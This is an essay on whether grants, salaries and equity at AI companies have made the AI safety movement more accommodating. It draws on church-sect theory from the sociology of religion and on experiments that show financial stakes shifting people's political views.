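# Money, careers and equity as pressures towards accommodation in the AI safety movement

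## The claim and the people it concerns

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders, advocates and organisations who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and who work to prevent one. In the early 2000s it was a small group with little money. Today it has large donors, well-paid posts at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and members who own valuable shares in those companies. Some members and some outsiders suspect that prosperity has made the movement more accommodating. Their suspicion resembles a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that religious groups at odds with society come to accept it as their members rise in status.

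### From mailing lists to the stock market

The movement has no sharp boundary. Harding (2025) and a co-author point out that the simplest definition of AI safety would include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, whereas people in the field tend to define its goal by catastrophic risks from future systems. The suspicion of softening concerns this narrower group. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes it as a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, which sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It is separate from the "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause. Much of its money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. A safety researcher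 at Anthropic belongs to both the AI safety movement and the industry, while a colleague in sales with the same kind of shares may belong only to the industry.

People worried about advanced AI before there was much money in the field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the worry to the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine able to design better machines and added that all would be well provided it was docile enough to control. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers of one. Its early circle talked online, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that a draft paper was circulated on a mailing list called SL4 in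 April 2002. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public.

Large donors followed. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how this happened at Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation, had declined in 2011 to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, but in 2015 the foundation reversed its position on both the institute and the cause. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the following year the foundation began to give more to AI safety, OpenAI's safety work sped up and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley. The field was slower to gain respectability, and a computer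 science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that working on such a "fringe" topic would mean losing the funding that supported students.

In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on the risks of the most advanced models. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in the largest public offering on record. More than a hundred people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters that day, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety.

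### How shares tie an employee to a company

Equity means shares in a company, or rights to shares, and it often makes up a large part of an AI company employee's pay. The employee comes to own the promised equity gradually, on a vesting schedule. Carta's *Vesting* describes the usual schedule for start-ups, in which the employee owns none of the grant for the first year, gains a quarter of it at the end of that year, and then gains one forty-eighth of the grant each month until the end of the fourth year.

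A hypothetical engineer, Ines, joins the safety team of a private AI company with a grant of 4,800 shares. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets none. After twelve months she owns 1,200, and each further month adds 100. After 30 months she owns 3,000, and 1,800 have yet to vest. If the shares are then worth $200 each, she has $600,000 on paper and would give up another $360,000 by resigning. Terms vary between companies. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI dropped a rule requiring new staff to work six months before any equity vested.

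Ines cannot spend her $600,000, because no stock exchange trades the shares. She may owe tax on them before she can sell any, a problem Wilson (2026) describes in *AI liquidity*. Private companies address this with a tender offer, which lets staff sell shares before a listing. In an example from Carta's *A founder's guide to the tender offer*, an investor names a price, the board approves it and the offer stays open for 20 business days. Sometimes the company itself buys the shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that when Anthropic bought back shares in May 2025, it let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their holdings, up to a limit of $2 million each. If Ines's company copied those terms and counted only vested shares, she could sell 600 of them for $120,000, while the value of the other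 $480,000 would still rise and fall with the company.

A stock market listing gradually loosens employees' financial tie to their company. Anthropic allowed employees to sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after its first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*; after that, most employees must set the number, price and date of each sale well in advance.

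A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. On its own, it restricts only those who choose to sign. It becomes much stronger if the company makes a leaver's vested shares depend on signing, as OpenAI did in its exit papers until 2024. Ines, at month 30, would then have to choose between her freedom to criticise and $600,000 she had already earned.

One engineer's remarks barely affect a huge company's share price, so she gains almost nothing directly by sounding cheerful about AI. But she has a strong reason to keep her job until her shares vest, and she may also want, perhaps without noticing, to believe that the company deserves to succeed. Once she has sold her shares, the pressure may reverse, since she can afford to resign and speak out. If equity influences what people say, changes in their statements should cluster around the dates when they vest, sell or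 leave.

### Grants, careers and equity

Money could reach the movement's views through grants as well, and through ordinary pay.

An institute that depends on one foundation for most of its budget has reason to avoid work the foundation would dislike. But a funder who fears catastrophe will pay people to study it, and that may keep a movement at odds with industry for longer than it could otherwise afford. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts a recipient as captured when its relationship with its funders weakens its capacity to produce findings that threaten their interests. By that test, links between funders and companies matter more than the size of the grant. In 2023, Vox reported, Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker on AI governance sat on Anthropic's board.

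Salaries and career prospects put pressure on individuals. OpenAI advertised its "Head of Preparedness" post, a senior job on AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The job also brings status, colleagues and access to models that outsiders cannot study. The prospect of such a job may influence people before they are hired. A researcher at a charity who hopes to join an AI company in three years has a reason to be careful about what she says now.

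Equity adds a stake in one firm's fortunes. Almost everybody at Anthropic has such a stake, and an estimate in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* puts about 96% of the staff above $1 million. Equity can also fund grants. Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge to charity, so non-profits that have never owned shares may come to depend on Anthropic's share price.

### What the claim asserts

The claim is that grants, jobs and shares raised the income, occupational status and prestige of the movement's members, and that this rise made the movement more accommodating. The rise is hard to deny. Whether the movement has softened is open to dispute, and the causal link is harder still to establish, since people can move towards AI companies for reasons unrelated to pay. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need to experiment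 on the most advanced models. A researcher who agreed might accept a lower salary to join a company. Establishing the causal link would require knowing what the same people would have said and done with the same evidence but without the money.

The accusation also comes from inside the movement. *What just happened?*, an essay on the movement's recent history, suggests that alignment researchers are often less open to rethinking because they want to stay inside networks of power, money and ideological security. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on their developers' or users' intentions.) The essay adds that these researchers think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any comparable community, so its complaint is more about pressure than character.

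People who argue over the claim often confuse three different events: a person changes belief, a person keeps the belief but says less, or the movement's membership changes. Suppose that a hundred members put the chance of catastrophe at 40%, and that ten years later the average public estimate in the movement is 20%. All hundred may have changed their minds, or all may still think 40% but say 20%. Or the original hundred may think and say what they always did, but two hundred newcomers who say 10% have joined. The last case is a selection effect, a difference caused by who joins or stays, not by a change in any individual.

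Changed beliefs, silence and turnover would all produce the same average, so other evidence is needed to distinguish them. Interviews with the same people over many years could reveal changed beliefs. A gap between anonymous and signed answers would point to silence, and staff and membership records would show turnover. Anthropic's staff has certainly changed. Nolan puts its headcount above 5,000, far more people than the safety community that supplied its first employees could have provided. The company also tries to select for commitment. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relays reporting by Axios and *Fortune*, Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety's sake and the stock fell to zero. The question may not work well, since any candidate can guess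 the answer the interviewer hopes to hear.

### How to recognise accommodation

Tension is the degree to which a group differs from, separates itself from and meets opposition from the society around it. Accommodation is a fall in tension: the group drops or softens beliefs, demands or conduct that set it against powerful institutions. For AI safety the observable signs are these:

- the risk that members state in public, including how likely they think a catastrophe is and how soon it might come;
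- the policies they demand, where a ban on some kind of development asks more of companies than a licence does, and a licence more than voluntary testing;
- their willingness to work for AI companies;
- their willingness to criticise those companies, especially by name.

No single sign proves accommodation. A researcher may lower a risk estimate because an experiment went well, or ask for a modest law because a strong one has no chance of passing. The signs can also point in different directions for the same person. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei's statements on risk and policy show little sign of accommodation,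 but his conduct looks more like it, because the company went on building advanced models and sold shares to the public on the strength of them.

People in the movement also don't all move in the same direction. The protesters on listing day wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI autonomously. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". If company staff grow milder while people outside grow angrier, an average across the whole movement could stay the same even though both groups have changed.

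### What a conflict of interest does and does not establish

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an impartial judgment and stand to gain from a particular answer. The fullest account comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* separates the primary interest, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research, from secondary interests, which include money but also promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most secondary interests are legitimate. The conflict is the risk that they will carry too much weight, so it exists even if they sway nobody. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition. They are based on circumstances because outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and the person may not be aware of them either.

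Owning shares is not enough to create such a conflict. According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, other people must also be relying on the owner's judgment. If Ines runs the tests that decide whether a model is safe to release, the public relies on her, and her shares may gain if the model passes. If she runs the payroll instead, she owns the same shares but nobody relies on her opinion of the model. Anthropic used this reasoning when it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to elect directors. Vox reported that the trustees would receive modest pay and no equity. Equity might have inclined them to put the share price before safety.

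Ines may still pass the model because it is safe, and a colleague who owns no shares may fail it by mistake. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. Critics have questioned why Anthropic dwells on disaster while presenting itself as the answer, and in their view a shareholder might profit from alarm.

The claim about money is also separate from the question of whether AI is dangerous. Good and Yudkowsky voiced their concerns before anyone could make a fortune from them, so money did not create the worry, though its age does not make it correct. A movement could soften its position or hold firm whether or not the danger is real. But a conflict of interest does affect how much weight testimony deserves. Someone who cannot check Ines's opinion of a model has reason to rely on it less when she has $960,000 in vested and unvested shares that depend on the company. If she publishes an experiment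 that other researchers can repeat, they can judge the result without trusting her.

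## The sociological theory: why rising status should make a movement accommodating

Sociologists of religion spent much of the twentieth century studying a similar suspicion about churches. They started from the terms "church" and "sect", which the German scholars Max Weber and Ernst Troeltsch had given technical meanings. Weber distinguished the two by how people join. A church gains most of its members by birth, and a sect gains most of its members by individual decision. Troeltsch, a theologian, paid more attention to how far a group compromises with the world around it. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Church-Sect Theory*, the American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr made the distinction dynamic. In *The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929), he treated church and sect as the ends of a scale and studied how groups move along it.

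### From Niebuhr to Stark and Bainbridge

Niebuhr believed that Protestant sects begin among the poor. A *Book Review* (2022) of his work quotes him calling the sect "the child of an outcast minority". People without a voice in church or state formed their own congregations and lived by strict rules. Sober and thrifty members then prospered, and their children grew up in the faith without having to choose it. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, had already feared that people who rose in the world through their religion would forget it.

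O'Dea, in *Sects and Cults*, reports Niebuhr's conclusion that a sect in the strict sense cannot outlast its founding generation. Liston Pope, whose 1942 study covered the churches in a North Carolina mill town, thought much of the accommodation often came sooner, while the founders were still alive. Pope's version is more useful for AI safety because many of the people who started that movement still work in it.

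The theory had a weakness in its definitions. Scholars distinguished sects from churches by size, doctrine, type of leader and even members' average income. If low income is part of what makes a group a sect, the claim that richer sects turn into churches is true by definition and explains nothing. In 1963 the sociologist Benton Johnson proposed a single test of whether a group accepts its social environment, as a church does, or rejects it, as a sect does. Stark and Bainbridge built their idea of tension on this test. Lawson (2001) explains in *Sectarian Groups and Social Issues* that tension can come from members' beliefs and way of life, if outsiders find these peculiar or offensive, or from an organisation's dealings with the state and other institutions.

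Once income was no longer part of the definition, evidence could refute the claimed link between income and accommodation. Stark and Bainbridge examined that link in chapter 7 of *The Future of Religion* (1985), "Sect Transformation and Upward Mobility: The Missing Mechanisms". Earlier sociologists had attributed members' rise to the diligence and frugality of sect life. Stark and Bainbridge argued that much of the rise would happen even if the sect taught its members nothing useful.

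### The steps of the mechanism

*Social Mobility and Sect Transformation* (Everton, 2005) sets out the argument. A sect recruits disproportionately from people who lack wealth, power and prestige. Their children do better on average, so over time a growing share of members have a stake in the existing order. These members grow less willing to bear the costs of radical belief, and they try to bring the group's teaching and habits closer to what their neighbours accept. The milder group then appeals to people of higher status, who join, raise the group's average status further and press for more softening. The cycle repeats until the sect has become a church. Members who preferred the old strictness break away and found a new sect.

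The outline doesn't explain why prosperous members should get their way over the rest. *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* (Pitchford, Bader and Stark, 2001) argues that people with good jobs, incomes and education tend to have the most control over a movement, and that they also tend to prefer rewards in this life to promises about the next. It adds that someone who can afford an expensive house will want a religion that allows it.

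### Regression to the mean

The novel part of the theory concerns the children. Regression to the mean is the statistical tendency of people far from the average on some trait to have children who are closer to it. Everton quotes two conditions from the 1985 chapter: the trait must cluster around the population mean, and it must vary over time or between generations. For a trait with the same spread in both generations, the rule is:

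expected child score = mean + r × (parent's score − mean)

Here r is the correlation between parents' and children's positions. At r = 1 children would on average match their parents exactly, and at r = 0 knowing the parents' position would not help predict the children's.

Suppose that a sect recruits parents who average one standard deviation below the mean on some trait that helps people get ahead, and that r is 0.5. With the mean set at zero, their children's expected score is 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, which is half as far below the mean. On a scale like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, parents at 85 would have children averaging 92.5. If the same correlation held for another generation, the grandchildren would average a quarter of a deviation below the mean, so the largest gain comes in the first generation. The formula gives only an average, so some children would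 score lower than their parents.

The sect does not cause this improvement. A chess club that recruited only from the bottom of society would see the same rise in status among its members' children.

By the same arithmetic, average status should fall from one generation to the next in a movement that recruits from the top. AI safety drew heavily on researchers, programmers and graduates of selective universities. If such recruits stand 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and r is again 0.5, their children will average 0.75 above it. On this step alone, the theory would predict that AI safety families lose status and have less and less reason to accommodate. This prediction matters little in practice, because the movement recruits adults and is too young for members' children to have replaced them.

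Religious movements can also start with high-status members. Pitchford and colleagues note that recent movements founded by Indian gurus recruited far more than their share of highly educated white Americans. They also describe a survey by the sociologist Eileen Barker, who questioned 1,017 people as they arrived at their first service of the Unification Church, the "Moonies". Those who went on to join had often given up quite successful careers. These sociologists call such groups cults, meaning only that their beliefs are new to the society around them, whereas a sect revives an old faith. AI safety had no parent church to break from, so by that definition it is closer to a cult. Stark and Bainbridge put their chapter on mobility in the part of their book about sects and covered cults in a separate part.

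Stark himself later doubted that religious protest begins among the poor. His *Upper class asceticism* (2003) points to dozens of studies in which class was barely related to religious belief, if at all. According to the summary in Hermitary's *Article Reviews*, it also finds that Christian ascetics in the Middle Ages and afterwards came largely from wealthy families. This is also a problem for the later steps of the theory, because these ascetics had a large stake in the world as it was and gave it up.

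### The growing stake within one career

A person can acquire a stake in the status quo within one generation. Ines, the imaginary engineer with 4,800 shares, owned none of them when she joined her company's safety team and had $600,000 on paper thirty months later. If the theory is useful for understanding AI safety, it is probably because it describes how people acquire such a stake, though in AI safety this takes a few years rather than two generations.

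Ines's stake differs from the kind Niebuhr had in mind. A Methodist who became a prosperous grocer grew attached to respectable society in general, and his shop did not depend on the gin trade that his preacher condemned. Ines owns part of a firm that builds the technology her movement fears. The pressure on her may therefore be stronger than the pressure on the grocer, but also narrower, since she could stay radical about most things and soften only towards her employer or companies like it. Researchers can use experiments, but not church histories, to settle whether a stake like hers changes what a person believes.

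Economists have also analysed the burdens that strict belief places on members. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, treats a religion as a club whose members produce its benefits together. Hymns sound better when everyone sings, so a member who attends but stays silent enjoys the singing without contributing to it. Burdens such as odd clothes and forbidden foods drive such people away, because they make belonging not worth the trouble for anyone half-hearted. The remaining members are committed, so each gets more out of the group. But *Why Evangelical Churches Thrive* (2011) notes that excessive demands drive off everyone, including future members.

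The burden of a rule depends on what a member gives up by obeying it. McBride (2005) models denominations as competitors that choose how strict to be, with a public whose ideal levels of strictness differ. Higher wages shift demand towards less strict religion, and denominations adjust to keep their members. A rule within AI safety against working for AI companies would work in much the same way. In 2005, people would have given up almost nothing by obeying it, because hardly anyone had such an offer. Someone who could have the $555,000 post that OpenAI advertised would give up that salary plus equity, minus what their next best job pays. A group that kept the rule would therefore lose some able people. It could keep them by dropping the rule, but would then lose its way of distinguishing committed members from those who want the prestige of safety work without giving anything up for it.

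Iannaccone meant the model to cover political parties, communes and work groups as well as churches, so applying it to the AI safety movement is within its intended scope. The model also suggests why members who gain nothing from higher pay resist softening. They see the group they joined becoming less demanding and, for them, less valuable.

### Everton's test of mobility

Everton used American conservative Protestants, a category that includes evangelicals, fundamentalists and Pentecostals, to test the claim that sectarian groups rise faster than others. From the General Social Surveys of 1991 to 2000, which sample American adults, he took 3,229 white men who still belonged to the broad religious tradition of their childhood. He sorted the men and their fathers into five occupational classes, from lowest to highest: farming, lower manual, upper manual, lower non-manual and upper non-manual.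 A farmer's son who reached an upper non-manual job had therefore risen four steps. He also divided the men by religion into conservative Protestants, mainline Protestants, Catholics and everyone else, which produced a table of 100 cells.

Conservative Protestants had started lower than mainline Protestants. Of their fathers, 19% farmed, compared with 15% of mainline Protestants' fathers, and 21% held upper non-manual jobs, compared with 37%. In the model Everton based most of his conclusions on, the odds of a one-step rise were 1.99 times as high for conservative Protestants as for other men, and the odds of a four-step rise were 7.69 times as high.

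The larger figure comes from a model that adjusts for the number of fathers and sons in each class, but the raw percentages are much closer together. Among farmers' sons, 27% of conservative Protestants reached the top class, compared with 26% of Catholics and 23% of mainline Protestants. Only 105 men in the whole sample were farmers' sons who reached the top class.

A count from the tables in Everton's appendix shows that about 46% of conservative Protestant sons ended in a higher class than their fathers, against 40% of mainline Protestants, 40% of Catholics and 33% of the rest. But sons whose fathers were already in the top class could not rise. Without those sons, the share that rose is 57% for conservative Protestants, 63% for mainline Protestants, 59% for Catholics and 60% for the rest. Conservative Protestants rose more often because more of them started below the top class. Regression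 to the mean predicts this, and Everton makes a similar argument in reply to the objection that his result merely reflects the many farming fathers. There is no sign in these figures that a sectarian upbringing helped sons rise faster than other men.

His statistical tests disagreed about whether religion belonged in the model at all. One model gave every religious group the same pattern of mobility, and a richer one let the pattern differ by religion. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. For tables like this one it is

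BIC = G² − df × ln(N)

where G² measures how badly the model fits, df is the number of degrees of freedom that remain, and N is the sample size. A lower score is better. With 3,229 men, ln(N) is about 8.08, so each added term must reduce the misfit by at least that much to earn its place. The model without religious differences scored 65.70 − 55 × 8.08, or about −379. The richer one scored 33.79 − 41 × 8.08, or about −297. Its 14 extra terms had reduced the misfit by 32, when BIC required 113.

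Everton preferred the richer model because of a more lenient test, the likelihood-ratio test, which measures only how often chance would produce an improvement that large, in this case about four times in a thousand. But he had chosen some of the terms by searching the data for ones that helped, which makes that probability look more impressive than it is.

Everton's study is about jobs and does not measure tension, so it cannot show that rising men made their churches more accommodating. He cites other research in which conservative Protestants moved closer to their society on abortion, gender roles and civil rights, but he did not ask whether the men who rose were the ones whose views changed. His sample also leaves out anyone who changed religious tradition, such as a farmer's son who became a banker and joined a fashionable Episcopal church, even though the theory is about people like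 him.

### Groups that held firm or turned back

Niebuhr assumed that groups could move only towards the church end of the scale. Finke and Stark (2001), in *The new holy clubs*, argued that religious organisations that depend on attracting members can also move back towards higher tension, and they tested parts of this argument on Methodist congregations. Lawson objects that they found certain pastors and congregations that had turned, but no whole denomination. He thinks the Mormons may be one. They assimilated into American life and gained social standing in the first half of the twentieth century, but from mid-century their leaders and many ordinary members pulled back because they feared losing their identity as a people apart. Some scholars of Mormonism believe that the assimilation never stopped. Lawson considers the Southern Baptists and the Missouri Synod Lutherans clearer cases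 of reversal.

Some sects never soften much. The Amish and the Hutterites withdrew to their own territory. Jehovah's Witnesses stayed in the cities, and O'Dea attributes their resistance to a social separation that keeps members from close ties with outsiders. Safety researchers at an AI company lack this protection because they work with colleagues who may not share their fears. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's entry *Stark, Rodney*, Finke and Stark had denied in an earlier book that the movement from sect to church was inevitable. They attributed its frequency to people's mixed motives about religion.

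Rising status may also matter less than the theory implies. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Mobility (Social)* lists four studies, published between 1976 and 1993, that dispute whether mobility plays a major part when Americans change denomination. Family and other social ties mattered much more. These studies weaken the general idea that people fit their religion to their income, but they don't directly contradict the claim that members whose status has risen change the church they are in, because they concern people who switch churches.

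Lawson's histories contain other causes of accommodation. The Mormons gave up polygamy and theocracy in the 1890s under political, economic and military threats from the federal government, which explain the change without rising incomes. The Seventh-day Adventists, who had refused military service in the Civil War, softened more slowly. They wanted accreditation for their medical school and then for the colleges that supplied its students. To get it, the colleges had to send their teachers to secular universities for doctorates. Accreditation also improved graduates' prospects, so mobility was partly a result of accommodation in this case. After the Second World War the church accepted government money for its schools and hospitals, which brought more conformity. An AI safety institute that sought government contracts or university recognition could become more accommodating in the same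 way, even if nobody became rich.

### Whether a theory of churches fits AI safety

Some writers already consider belief about advanced AI a religion. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes the argument of the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of futurist ideas that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres calls the bundle a secular religion that offers immortality and a paradise in space, and compares fears of an AI apocalypse to the Last Judgement. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain affiliated with Harvard, says that people who fear AI and people who want to speed up its development quarrel like religious denominations.

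Others reject the comparison. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL idea is highly polemical and ignores much of the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community around AI safety, objects to being lumped in with the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to transform life much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone. Brennan concedes some overlap, and compares the two sides to different kinds of Lutherans, who dislike each other most.

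Torres's view, if correct, would make the sociological theory harder to apply. If people who fear AI and people who are enthusiastic about it share one faith, a safety researcher who joins an AI company has only moved from one wing of that faith to the other and has not accommodated to the society outside it.

The theory also applies to secular groups, since they too can be in tension with their surroundings. O'Dea extends the pattern to Europe's social democratic parties, drawing on a 1911 study by Robert Michels. These parties began in opposition to the existing order but settled into it as they gained members and officials, and protest groups such as the Spartacus group in Germany arose in response. AI safety has more in common with such a party than with the Amish, and the 2026 split over Anthropic somewhat resembles these breakaways.

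The comparison with religion is weakest on evidence. Stark and Bainbridge argue that religion rests on "compensators", promises of future reward that nobody can check by observation. A church therefore has no new data to draw on when it revises its teaching on the afterlife. But researchers can test at least some of the AI safety movement's beliefs, for example about whether a model deceives its users or how quickly its abilities grow. A change of doctrine that would look like accommodation in a church may therefore just be the movement learning from evidence.

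Critics have also called church-sect theory vague, hard to test and tied to particular times and places, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Everton, Lawson, and Finke and Stark all studied churches, so applying their work to the AI safety movement is an argument by analogy.

### Four rival explanations

If positions in the movement have softened, its members' rise is one possible cause among several, and the alternatives should leave different traces.

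Selection is the simplest alternative explanation. Pitchford and colleagues point out that members who grow richer than their religion allows may leave it. The group they leave then stays as strict as before. Similarly, AI companies may hire people who were always comfortable with building advanced models. Under selection, each person's views would stay much the same over the years, and newcomers would hold mild views from their first day, before any shares had vested. The mobility account predicts that the same people change as their stake grows. The two explanations are hard to separate late in the process, because in Stark and Bainbridge's cycle the softened group attracts higher-status recruits. They differ most at the start, when long-standing members should be the first to soften if mobility is the cause.

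New evidence can change a group whose beliefs can be tested. The Adventists came out of a movement that broke up because its prediction that Christ would return in 1844 failed. Evidence can also favour a group. Pitchford and colleagues mention that around 1900 the treatments of Christian Science compared well with those of conventional doctors. If evidence is what changes minds in AI safety, opinions should shift in both directions, soon after particular experiments or accidents, and among people with and without shares. The mobility account does not explain why a researcher would become more alarmed while her shares are rising in value.

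Some members may moderate what they say in order to gain influence from inside. Christian monks objected to the church's compromises but, as O'Dea notes, mostly stayed within it and pressed for reform. The Adventists of 1941 asked to be known as "conscientious cooperators" and trained their young men as army medics, so they were on good terms with the military and still did not carry weapons. If members are following this strategy, their private estimates of the danger should hold steady while their public demands grow milder, and only on subjects that affect their access. They should also leave when access achieves nothing, even if they forfeit unvested shares, whereas the mobility account predicts that those with the most to lose will leave last. Anyone whose convictions have faded can call the change a strategy, and may sincerely believe it, so the claim is more convincing from someone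 who stated in advance what would make them resign.

Dependence on funders can soften a group even if its members have not risen in status. Pitchford and colleagues warn that wealthy patrons may force a movement into unwanted compromises. In Gastonia, the mill town Pope studied, the mill owners subsidised the churches, and the churches sided with the owners against a communist-led strike in 1929, according to the Kirkus review of *Millhands and Preachers*. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society adds that ministers in the working-class churches were more likely than those uptown to favour the strikers, but that people sympathetic to the owners controlled all the churches. If AI safety works this way, badly paid staff at a charity should soften as much as rich ones, positions should change when the main donor changes, and groups that live on small donations should hold out longest. Grantees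 could also stay radical while their salaries rose if their donor still feared AI.

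## Experiments on whether a financial stake changes what people believe

Church histories cannot isolate the effect of money on belief, because people who grow rich usually change their work, friends and neighbourhood as well. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets a financial stake. If the two groups' beliefs later differ by more than chance would produce, the stake is the likely cause. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments with shares, price forecasts and threatened losses, though the sums were small and none of the experiments concerned AI.

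### Shares and votes in Israel

For *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo recruited 1,345 Jewish Israelis before the general election of March 2015. They offered a financial asset worth about $50 or $100 to 1,036 of them, chosen at random, and nothing to the other 309. Most of the assets tracked an Israeli or Palestinian bank, telecoms company or stock index, and 206 people received vouchers to buy into an index. For up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings each week. Anyone who entered no decision lost that tenth, which gave people a reason to keep following the market.

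People who guess the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. Jha and Shayo therefore put the political questions in separate surveys, which were among 110 that participants received from anonymous senders in February and March. When Jha and Shayo later asked participants what researchers could learn from the study, one mentioned the election and seven mentioned some other link to politics.

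The Israeli left and right divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. In the group without assets, 24.8% voted for parties of the left, which wanted to restart peace talks, and 35.8% voted for parties of the right, which were sceptical of them. In the group offered assets, the figures were 30.9% and 31.2%. Adjusted for past votes and personal characteristics, the left's share was about 6 percentage points higher in the group offered assets, and the right's was 4.4 points lower. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the left's in about one in a hundred such experiments, and one as large as the right's in about seven in a hundred.

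These figures count everyone who was offered an asset, including the fifth or so who never took it up. Among those who did, Jha and Shayo estimate a gain of 7.3 points for the left and a loss of 5.4 for the right. They had recruited extra centrist voters, who change sides easily. When they reweighted the sample to match the electorate, the left's gain was 4.3 points and the right's loss was 5.1.

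### Self-interest or attention

Peace overtures tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so a shareholder might have voted for the left simply to make money. To test this, Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the asset group on the weekend before the election and let the others trade for two more weeks. Those cashed out no longer stood to gain from their assets if the left won. If profit explained the votes, they should have voted like the people who never had assets.

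People who no longer held assets on election day had shifted more than people who still did. On a scale from 0 for a vote for the right to 1 for a vote for the left, the shifts were 0.077 and 0.038. Assets worth $50 had almost as much effect as assets worth $100, and people who held more shares on election day did not shift more than people who held fewer.

The assets seem to have changed what people paid attention to. Recipients read more financial newspapers and knew more about the stock market's recent performance, but no more about politics. They were somewhat more likely to expect a peace agreement to help Israel's economy, but no more likely to expect it to help them personally. Jha and Shayo calculate that the expectation about Israel's economy and a greater emphasis on economic issues together account for about 30% of the increased support for peace initiatives. They describe this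 part of the analysis as exploratory, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

A follow-up survey a year later reached 943 of the participants. People who had been offered assets were still about 5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the left, but the difference in support for particular concessions was no longer clear.

The Israeli voters changed their minds about what was good for the country, though they had almost nothing to gain, and many kept the new view after the assets were gone. This differs from the usual suspicion about shareholders, which is that they knowingly drop opinions that would cost them money. If shares affect AI company staff the way the assets affected these voters, selling the shares would not bring the old opinions back. A search for changed statements around the dates when employees sell could then find nothing, even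 if the shares had changed their minds years earlier.

It is also unclear whether such a change is a distortion. A voter who learns that conflict is expensive may be better informed. Ines, the imaginary engineer, may follow her company's customers and rivals more closely because she owns part of it, and learn true things about the benefits of AI. But if her shares lead her to read about revenue and not about ways a model could deceive its users, her overall view can become lopsided even though evidence supports each of her beliefs.

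The kind of asset probably matters too. Jha and Shayo used broad indices, banks and telecoms companies, and they expected that large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict would have had a weaker effect. Ines's holding is similarly narrow. It is in one company, and a law that slowed AI development might reduce its value. Jha and Shayo also warn that larger holdings could still act as a direct incentive.

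### Shares and trust in markets in England

A second experiment came closer to measuring accommodation. Margalit and Shayo (2021), in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, studied about 2,700 adults in England, most of whom had never invested in the stock market. They gave 1,560 of them £50 each to invest over six weeks. Some traded shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, and others traded assets whose value depended on the results of American baseball teams. A further group traded with fantasy money. A control group of 520 did not trade, according to an early draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017). As in Israel, participants answered the political questions in what looked like an unrelated survey.

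The researchers combined answers about inequality, personal responsibility and the role of luck in success into one index of values. In their summary for VoxEU, they report that trading moved people to the right by 9% to 12% of the distance between the average Labour voter and the average Conservative voter. For people who traded real shares with real money, the figure was 11% to 14%. In this group, support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market also rose by 7.5 percentage points, from about 24%. The shift in values largely persisted a year later.

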